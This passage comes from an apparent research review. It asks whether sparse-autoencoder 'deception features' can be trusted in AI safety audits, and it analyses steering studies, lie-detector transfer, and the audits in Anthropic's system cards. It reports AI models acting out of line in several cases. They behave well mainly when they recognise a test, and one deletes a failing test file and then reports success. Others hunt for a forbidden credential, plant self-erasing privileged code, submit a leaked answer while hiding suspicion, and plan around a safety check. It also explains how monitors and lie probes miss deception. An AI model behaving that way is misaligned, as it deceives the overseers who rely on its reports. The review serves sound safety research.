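The third result fits poorly with the name "deception features", because turning these features up stopped the supposed deception more readily than it caused it.

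For comparison, the researchers steered 100 random groups of ten features, and the chosen ten had a significantly larger effect. But they drew the random groups from the rest of the same 112 features, so the comparison doesn't show that secrecy features matter more than unrelated ones. It also favours the chosen ten, because steering multiplies a feature's current value and so can't change a feature that is at zero. The chosen ten each fired on between 55 and 95 of the 100 prompts, while the others fired less often and had less chance to affect anything.

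A second, fairer comparison uses only the ten features. Lowering "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" together made the model reveal every withheld word, while lowering pairs of the other eight revealed 45.8% on average. Raising the two together produced new withholding in 17.3% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the other pairs.

Selecting features by their effect solves part of the problem, because a feature that passes has some influence on the model's output in the tested setting. A label based on top-activating texts cannot guarantee this. But the label now depends on what the researchers counted as deception, which here included obeying an instruction to keep a word secret. A feature that represents that instruction would pass the test but might not activate when a model lies about its own work.

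Steering a feature can also change a behaviour even if the feature does not fire when that behaviour arises unprompted, as in Bal's network. A selection procedure for monitoring would pick features that are active during a lie without steering and inactive during a matching honest answer. It would then ablate each one, with the usual controls, and repeat the test on other kinds of lies.

In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) scored each feature of DistilGPT-2, a very small model, by dividing its highest activation on false statements by its average activation on true ones. He removed up to 50 high-scoring features, retrained the model on false statements only, and repeated the cycle ten times. The deception score fell after each removal and recovered during the retraining. Meanwhile, the model got worse at predicting ordinary text, and its perplexity (lower is better) rose from 41.5 to 56.5.

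Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the network and hard to remove. The score is a weak basis for that, because a maximum is nearly always larger than a mean. A feature with a maximum of 10 and a mean of 0.1 on both sets would score 100 without distinguishing them. The experiment also had no control that removed random features, as Kapelko acknowledges.

### Features that flip when a model is told to lie

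Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) did not use feature labels in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to judge factual statements as true or false under three instructions: to be honest, to be deceptive and answer incorrectly, or simply to answer. Llama's accuracy on plain statements fell from 97% under the honest instruction to 10% under the deceptive one, so it was reversing answers it could have given correctly.

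The researchers then compared average feature values just before the answer. The honest and neutral instructions produced nearly the same pattern, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The deceptive instruction produced a clearly different pattern, and in Llama the change was greatest around layers 10 to 16. For each layer, they picked the two features whose averages differed most between the honest and deceptive instructions. One in layer 16 fired almost only under the honest instruction, and one in layer 32 fired strongly under the deceptive one.

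A feature that fires on honest answers but not on lies would be useful in a safety case, because the developer could require it to fire. If the feature were broken and never fired, the monitor would raise constant alarms, whereas a monitor using a deception feature with the same fault would never raise one.

However, these features may track the instruction rather than lying, because only the deceptive prompt contains the words "dishonest" and "deceptive". Long and colleagues did not steer or ablate the features to test their role. Their data allow a partial check, because Llama still gave the correct answer 32% of the time on negated statements under the deceptive instruction. If a feature tracks lying, its activation should differ between those correct answers and the lies. A feature that passed this check would still need testing on lies that nobody had requested.

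### SAE features and activations across types of lie

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compares detectors trained on features from a 131,072-feature SAE with detectors trained on the original activations, both from the same layer of Gemma-2-27B. The researchers trained the detectors on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other sorts of lie. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The last two columns are for detectors trained and tested on the same sort of lie, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive.

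| Lie | Activations | SAE features | Activations, same sort of lie | SAE features, same sort of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

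The SAE kept most of the usable information, since the two representations score about the same in every row. This does not show that the deception labels are accurate, because the detectors could use all 131,072 features regardless of label. The larger problem is that, with either representation, detectors trained on some lies were near chance on most others, even where the last columns show that the model's activations separate lies from honest answers.

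The detectors scored below chance on denials of hazardous knowledge, meaning they tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The effect was stronger in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, where a simple probe scored 0.14 at an early layer and 0.13 at a later one. At the default threshold, it caught at most 1% of these lies. A developer relying on that probe would have received almost no warnings when the model falsely denied dangerous knowledge, and such lies could make the results of a capability test look reassuring.

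Moustafa and colleagues think the model represents direct fabrications and denials made under safety pressure in opposite ways. They also mention a simpler cause, which is that their synthetic training examples differ from the test prompts. A denial of dangerous knowledge reads much like a cautious, honest refusal, so a detector that had learned something about tone would rank it as honest.

Training on a mixture of lies did not give the best results on any of the four tests, and the best single type of lie varied with the test and the layer. The researchers tested SAE features at only one layer and did no significance tests, so small differences in the table mean little. The failure to transfer is too large and consistent to depend on those differences.

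### A conclusion that depends on the label

Researchers have also used deception features to decide whether a model believes what it says. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, found that telling a model to focus on its own focusing often led it to claim subjective experience. To test whether such claims were role-play, they steered Llama 3.3 70B features labelled as related to deception and role-play, again through Goodfire. After the self-referential prompt, they asked Llama whether it was conscious. It said yes in 96% of 50 trials with the features turned down and in 16% with them turned up.

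They write that the result, taken at face value, implies that models may be "roleplaying their denials of experience rather than their affirmations". They do not claim that the models are conscious. But even the narrower inference about honesty holds only if turning these features down makes Llama more honest.

The Secret Agenda gives a reason to doubt it. One of the six features that Berg and colleagues show individually is labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". DeLeeuw and colleagues turned a feature with the same label fully down, and Llama still lied about being a Snail. The comparison isn't exact, because the game rewards lying so strongly that a modest push towards honesty might have no visible effect.

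The wording of the answers is also consistent with the features representing text about deception. When the features were turned up, Llama's denials included "My words are a fabrication of awareness" and a description of itself as a machine that maintains an illusion. Adding the theme of pretence to an answer about consciousness would produce denials like these, whatever the model believed.

Berg and colleagues also tested the features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama answered truthfully 44% of the time with the features turned down and 20% with them turned up, which they take as a sign that the features govern honesty in general. But they didn't compare either steered version with the unsteered model, so the difference could come entirely from damage done by turning the features up. Wrong answers on TruthfulQA can also be mistakes rather than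 lies.

Their other controls change the prompt. For example, steering produced no claims of experience after prompts about Roman history or about consciousness as a concept. These controls show that the effect depends on the self-referential prompt. The researchers would have had to steer unrelated features equally hard to show that it also depends on deception features.

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked eight open models roughly 50 questions on whether they are sentient, and the models consistently said no. They then used questions with known answers to train probes to detect whether a model believes the true answer is yes. To separate belief from output, they sometimes instructed the model to answer yes or no regardless of the truth. They also included questions where safety training gives a model reason to deny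 what it knows, such as how to assemble a firearm. The probes gave no clear evidence that the denials of sentience were untruthful.

Kaiser and Enderby suggest that steering may have made Llama believe it is sentient, rather than stopped it from lying. Their own evidence has a weakness similar to the one they criticize, because a probe trained on questions with known answers may not work on a question without one. They also asked their questions without the self-referential prompt, so the two studies did not examine the model in the same state.

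Further arguments now rely on the label. The LessWrong essay *claude and performative uncertainty* assumes the conclusion about role-played denials and extends it to Claude, arguing that Anthropic has trained Claude to misstate its beliefs about itself. The essay acknowledges that the steering was done only on Llama and that nobody outside Anthropic can steer Claude's features, and it asks Anthropic to repeat the experiment.

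A commenter there proposed comparing the probes and the features on the same model. The questions about firearms and drugs would be a good place to start, since there is little doubt that the model has the relevant knowledge. If the deception features fired when Llama's answers denied that knowledge, and turning them down made the answers truthful, there would be some evidence for the label before anyone relied on it in arguments about consciousness.

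## How developers use feature evidence in pre-release audits

Before releasing a model, a developer audits it for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour and publishes the results in a document called a *system card*. Since 2025, Anthropic's audits have included SAE features from the model under test. Under Grosse's 2024 sketch, a developer would rely on certain features staying inactive. In the published audits, researchers mostly use features to find transcripts worth reading or to come up with explanations, which they then test.

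### Features for fake content in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model that recognizes a test may behave well only because it is being watched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that a scenario looked like a test. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers also looked for this recognition in the model's activations. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version saved during *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They ran the SAE on an early and a final version of the model and ranked the features by how much their average values rose between the two on each set of test prompts. A language model wrote most of the labels, and people wrote their own for some features of interest.

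Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most on the tests for misbehaviour. The researchers concentrated on four features: "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". People wrote all four labels. The labels influenced which features the researchers pursued. A feature labelled as sexual role-play rose more than any other on the tests about financial crime, but the researchers left it out of the steering experiments.

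In those experiments, the researchers pushed the model's activations away from one direction at a time, at every token. They used the four features, six others with related labels, and four directions that did not come from the SAE. Each non-SAE direction was the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

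| Test | Answers that mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first test, steering against ten random features at the same strength caused no misaligned actions, so general disruption from steering does not explain the result. Even with steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of those prompts.

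In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention being tested, so a behavioural test would have recorded only a refusal. When the researchers steered the model away from the direction for being tested, it deleted the files.

Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognizing tests, and called for more realistic tests. This conclusion relies partly on the feature labels. The researchers acknowledged that their directions might mix recognizing a test with behaving well, but thought this unlikely given what the features respond to. The feature labelled "Fake or suspicious content" promotes the word "fraud" as well as "fake", and many of the scenarios involve fraud, so steering against it might simply make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing. In one steered answer, however, the model used data marked "DO NOT USE" while stating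 that this violated the policy, so it had noticed the problem. Steering against the direction for being tested, which has nothing to do with fraud, also changed behaviour.

The researchers also checked whether the four features predict what the model does without steering. Among 1,000 answers from an earlier version, they looked at those that did not mention a test, and the features separated misaligned answers from aligned ones only slightly better than chance. The features helped find a weakness in the tests, but a monitor built on them would have missed much of the misbehaviour.

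### Flagged training transcripts in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used features on a larger scale when it audited Claude Mythos Preview, which it released in April 2026 to selected partners only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model sets out the procedure:

1. An automated pipeline built pairs of texts that differed in a chosen concept, such as deception, distress or *reward hacking* (scoring well in training by unintended means). Researchers used the pairs to pick out features for each concept, and added others that they had noticed in earlier investigations.
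2. At intervals during post-training, they sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest value in each one.
3. They flagged a transcript if that value reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
4. A pipeline based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers dropped groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.
5. People read the most concerning groups.

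This procedure avoids some of the labelling problems. Using contrasting texts to pick features is safer than searching labels for the word "deception". Dropping the groups about reading and fiction helps distinguish text about deception from actual deception, although this step depends on Claude's judgment.

The threshold is relative to a calibration set, so each feature will flag roughly one in 100 transcripts that resemble that set, or about 10,000 in a million. It is used to decide which transcripts people read first, and would not work with Grosse's rule of withdrawing a model after a handful of firings. It also can't support a claim that the deception feature never fired, because some transcripts will nearly always be above it.

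One transcript came up because a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the computer for files about how its work would be scored. In another, a feature for guilt and shame fired while the model emptied files it had been asked to delete, after a bug had left it without a deletion tool. Anthropic worried that training on this episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions. Anyone reading the transcripts could see the search and the missing tool, whether or not the feature labels were right.

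Grosse had advised against training the model directly on feature values, and Anthropic never did so. However, it sometimes fixed training problems that it found using the features, so a weaker form of selection on the features remains.

The researchers also steered some of the features. In one session, an early version of the model needed a credential that it did not have, and the user insisted that it had done the task before. The model searched another program's memory for the credential while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired. Lowering this feature's activation made the model stick to ordinary methods. Raising it also reduced the searching, because the model refused and called the task unsafe. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad action more common and a larger one made it rarer. Anthropic interprets such features as representing both the forbidden action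 and disapproval of it. If so, an inactive feature could mean that the model is not representing the action or that it is not representing the disapproval.

Anthropic also found that a feature's effects often changed during post-training. It ran these analyses on various early versions of Mythos Preview, so the steering results may not hold for the released version.

### Descriptions from an activation verbalizer

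The Mythos Preview audit also used an *activation verbalizer*, an earlier version of the model that Anthropic had trained to describe the activation at one token in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains the method. A second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both models for a close match. A description that helps rebuild the activation can therefore score well even if some of its details are false.

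Anthropic warns that the verbalizer "may confabulate details", such as specifics of the context. It still regards a concept as well supported if the verbalizer mentions it consistently, especially at several tokens. Repetition rules out a one-off invention but does less to rule out a systematic error, because activations at nearby tokens are similar and the same verbalizer describes them all.

Anthropic found the clearest disagreement between the verbalizer and the SAE in a coding task. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, although the model never wrote about grading. The researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader and suspected that the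 SAE was too small to have learned one. Their suspicion fits the finding by Templeton and colleagues that rare concepts need very large dictionaries.

However, the prompt stated that most of the model's reward came from making the failing tests pass. The verbalizer's output could have reflected that sentence rather than any reasoning about how to satisfy a grader. Anthropic did not test whether awareness of a grader affected what the model did.

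The verbalizer's results across many transcripts are more convincing. In Anthropic's simulated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of recognizing a test, and most of these signs appeared only in the verbalizer's descriptions. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. In real internal coding sessions, about 0.3% of turns showed such signs, or seven of roughly 2,700. So the descriptions reflect some difference between tests and ordinary work. That difference may partly be how dramatic the situation is, since Anthropic notes that high-stakes real use could produce more false signs. A probe that Anthropic trained for the same purpose was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

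### OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature

OpenAI's best-known result with features comes from a research study rather than a release audit. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. The researchers compared SAE features before and after such training and steered the original model with candidate features. Of these, feature 10 pushed the model most strongly towards misalignment.

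The researchers labeled the feature only afterwards, based on what activated it and what the model wrote under steering. The training documents that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, it activated most on those meant to give the assistant a different character. The researchers named the feature "toxic persona" because it seemed to represent a simulated character rather than a single trait.

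The researchers selected the feature by its effect, so their finding that it can cause misalignment does not depend on its label. If the feature actually represented abusive speech, steering with it would still cause misalignment, and the researchers would only be wrong about why. The label would matter much more if a developer treated the feature's inactivity as a sign of good intentions, because a model that sabotaged its work without abusive language might never activate it.

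### Where auditors treat silence as evidence

Anthropic sometimes treats inactive features as reassuring in its audits. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, a feature for mystical and often harmful AI characters became less active over post-training, as did one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic took this as a sign of "a genuine increase in the model's alignment", which may be right. But the model also got better at recognizing these scenarios as tests over the same period, which could have made the features less active without making the model safer in real use.

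The other example involves an early version of Mythos Preview working on a task whose answer was stored in a database. Its instructions put those records off limits. The model then wrote an overly broad search to fix an unrelated problem, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic reports that no concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, "suggesting that this was genuinely accidental".

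The absence of concerning features is stronger evidence of an accident if those features usually fire during deliberate searches. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks that an accident and a deliberate search are equally likely, and that concerning features would fire in 10% of accidents. If they fire in 60% of deliberate searches, their absence raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 69%. If they fire in 95% of deliberate searches, their absence raises that probability to 95%. Anthropic does not report how often the features fire in deliberate searches for this case.

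Features for cheating fired strongly once the answer had appeared, so at least some relevant features were working in this session. But they were responding to a different act, and planning to find a forbidden answer may not look the same internally as deciding to use one. The transcript is probably better evidence that the model found the answer by accident, because it shows a plausible reason for the broad search. A mistake here would also do limited harm, because nobody was using the lack of earlier activation to certify the model as safe.

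### Why a wrong label costs less in an alarm

When a feature only selects transcripts for review, a person can check whether the label was right. A false alarm wastes some of the reviewer's time. A miss is more serious, but a feature can miss most cases and still be useful. Suppose a feature catches only a tenth of the cases of some bad behaviour, which occurs 50 times during training. If the misses are independent, the chance that the feature flags at least one case is over 99%. One flagged case may be enough for a developer to discover the problem and look for the others with different methods.

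The same feature would miss a single rare act nine times in ten, so it would give almost no assurance about one. Some of the behaviour that worries Anthropic is very rare. Anthropic's automated monitoring found clear cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. The misses may also not be independent, as with the earlier example of a feature that caught lies but never omissions.

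A label error also matters a lot when researchers use features to interpret behaviour that could be innocent. In one session, an early version of Mythos Preview lacked permission to edit some files, so it planted code in a configuration file that would run with extra privileges and then erase itself. In a code comment, the model explained the erasure as a way to keep later file comparisons clean, which Anthropic accepts is technically plausible. But features for concealment and strategic manipulation fired, and the verbalizer produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic cites such evidence from the cover-up cases as an indication that these versions of the model were aware that they were deceiving. Rereading the transcript cannot show whether the labels are right here, because researchers are using the labels to choose between the two explanations.

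Anthropic was more cautious about two other episodes. In the search for a credential, it found no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong. In the other, an automated safety check blocked a dangerous setting and the model planned a way around the block. Features for secrecy and evasion fired, and someone who had only this evidence could easily have reached a harsher verdict. But the verbalizer described the plan as legitimate, and Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong.

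### What the sabotage risk reports relied on

Anthropic's first full argument about the risk of sabotage, its October 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 (Bowman et al., 2025), made almost no use of features. Its three main claims were that the model is unreliable at highly complex tasks, can't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The evidence was nearly all behavioural. In one test, the model had to carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When it reasoned in writing first, it never managed to avoid mentioning the side task. For the claim about goals, Anthropic relied on more than a dozen kinds of behavioural test, hundreds of hours of human testing, monitoring, and the model's similarity to earlier ones. Anthropic had not used tools that read a model's internals "in any significant way", but expected them to give firmer assurance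 that a model was not undermining its tests.

METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but raised objections, mostly about what behaviour can't reveal. Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals without ever writing about them, especially since its training had put some pressure on its written reasoning. It might also recognize tests without saying so. METR was unimpressed by Anthropic's two exercises with model organisms, because the implanted behaviours were broad and easy to trigger. Despite these doubts, METR was reassured mainly by the model's limited ability and by experience with earlier models. Limited ability will provide less reassurance as models improve.

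Anthropic had originally planned a different argument. Bowman, in a talk the following month, described three largely independent parts, each of which was meant to show safety by itself:

- *Capability.* The model would not be able to commit catastrophic sabotage. Bowman found this doubtful for simple sabotage, because current models can already do considerable harm if nobody is monitoring them.
- *Alignment.* Evidence, possibly including interpretability, would show that the model does not intend sabotage. Bowman thought this almost worked and was fairly convinced that current models have no hidden malign intentions. But an unusual context might still throw a model off its normal character in a single transcript, and that could be enough to do damage.
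- *Control.* Developers would notice and stop an attempt in time. No leading developer had all the infrastructure to make this compelling.

Feature evidence cannot easily make up for weaknesses in the alignment part of the safety argument. If one strange context in a million changes the model's character, a feature that stays inactive during testing shows little about that context unless the tests include something like it. The team instead listed nine ways that sabotage could lead to catastrophe and argued separately that each was unlikely, drawing on a few dozen smaller claims. This lengthened the argument, but an error in one kind of evidence no longer invalidates a third of it.

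Interpretability had a larger part in the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), Anthropic claimed that its assessment, which included interpretability investigations, "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals" and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from an assessment of this kind. The first claim is like a report that a feature stayed silent, with the whole assessment in place of the feature, and the second is like the linking assumption. The lack of evidence is reassuring only to the extent that the second claim is true. Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model could deceive well enough to invalidate its evidence.

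If a model can tell tests from real use, a feature's inactivity in tests is weaker evidence that it will stay inactive in deployment. The feature may activate only in deployment, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on behaviour had been modest so far.

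Anthropic has since presented internal evidence as a check on its tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, puts the analyses of model internals under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment". Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the new estimate was based on behaviour rather than feature evidence.

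### When several weak methods agree

The best argument for using features despite their faults is that an audit can combine them with other imperfect methods. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the features that rose during training and the directions computed from contrasting prompts both pointed to recognition of tests. So did a third method, whose result could not have come from a labelling error because it uses neither features nor labels. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the output probabilities of Sonnet 4.5 and those of an older model, and the resulting model identified tests in its outputs more often and earlier.

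Agreement between the SAE and the verbalizer is weaker evidence, because both read activations from the same model. If a model is writing an exploit, its activations will probably represent malware whatever it intends. Features labelled "malware" and a description mentioning malicious code would then agree, and both could mislead a reader about the model's motives. Language models also do much of the interpretation. A language model wrote most of the feature labels for Sonnet 4.5. For Mythos Preview, Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, and an earlier version of the audited model wrote the verbalizer's descriptions.

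A shared error matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose three methods each miss a certain kind of deception 40% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it together only 6% of the time. Now suppose the methods share a step, such as a language model deciding what counts as deception, and this step fails in 30% of cases, causing all three to miss the deception. If each method also independently misses one in seven of the remaining cases, its overall miss rate is still 40%, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference. But all three now miss the deception together about 30% of the time, roughly five times as often.
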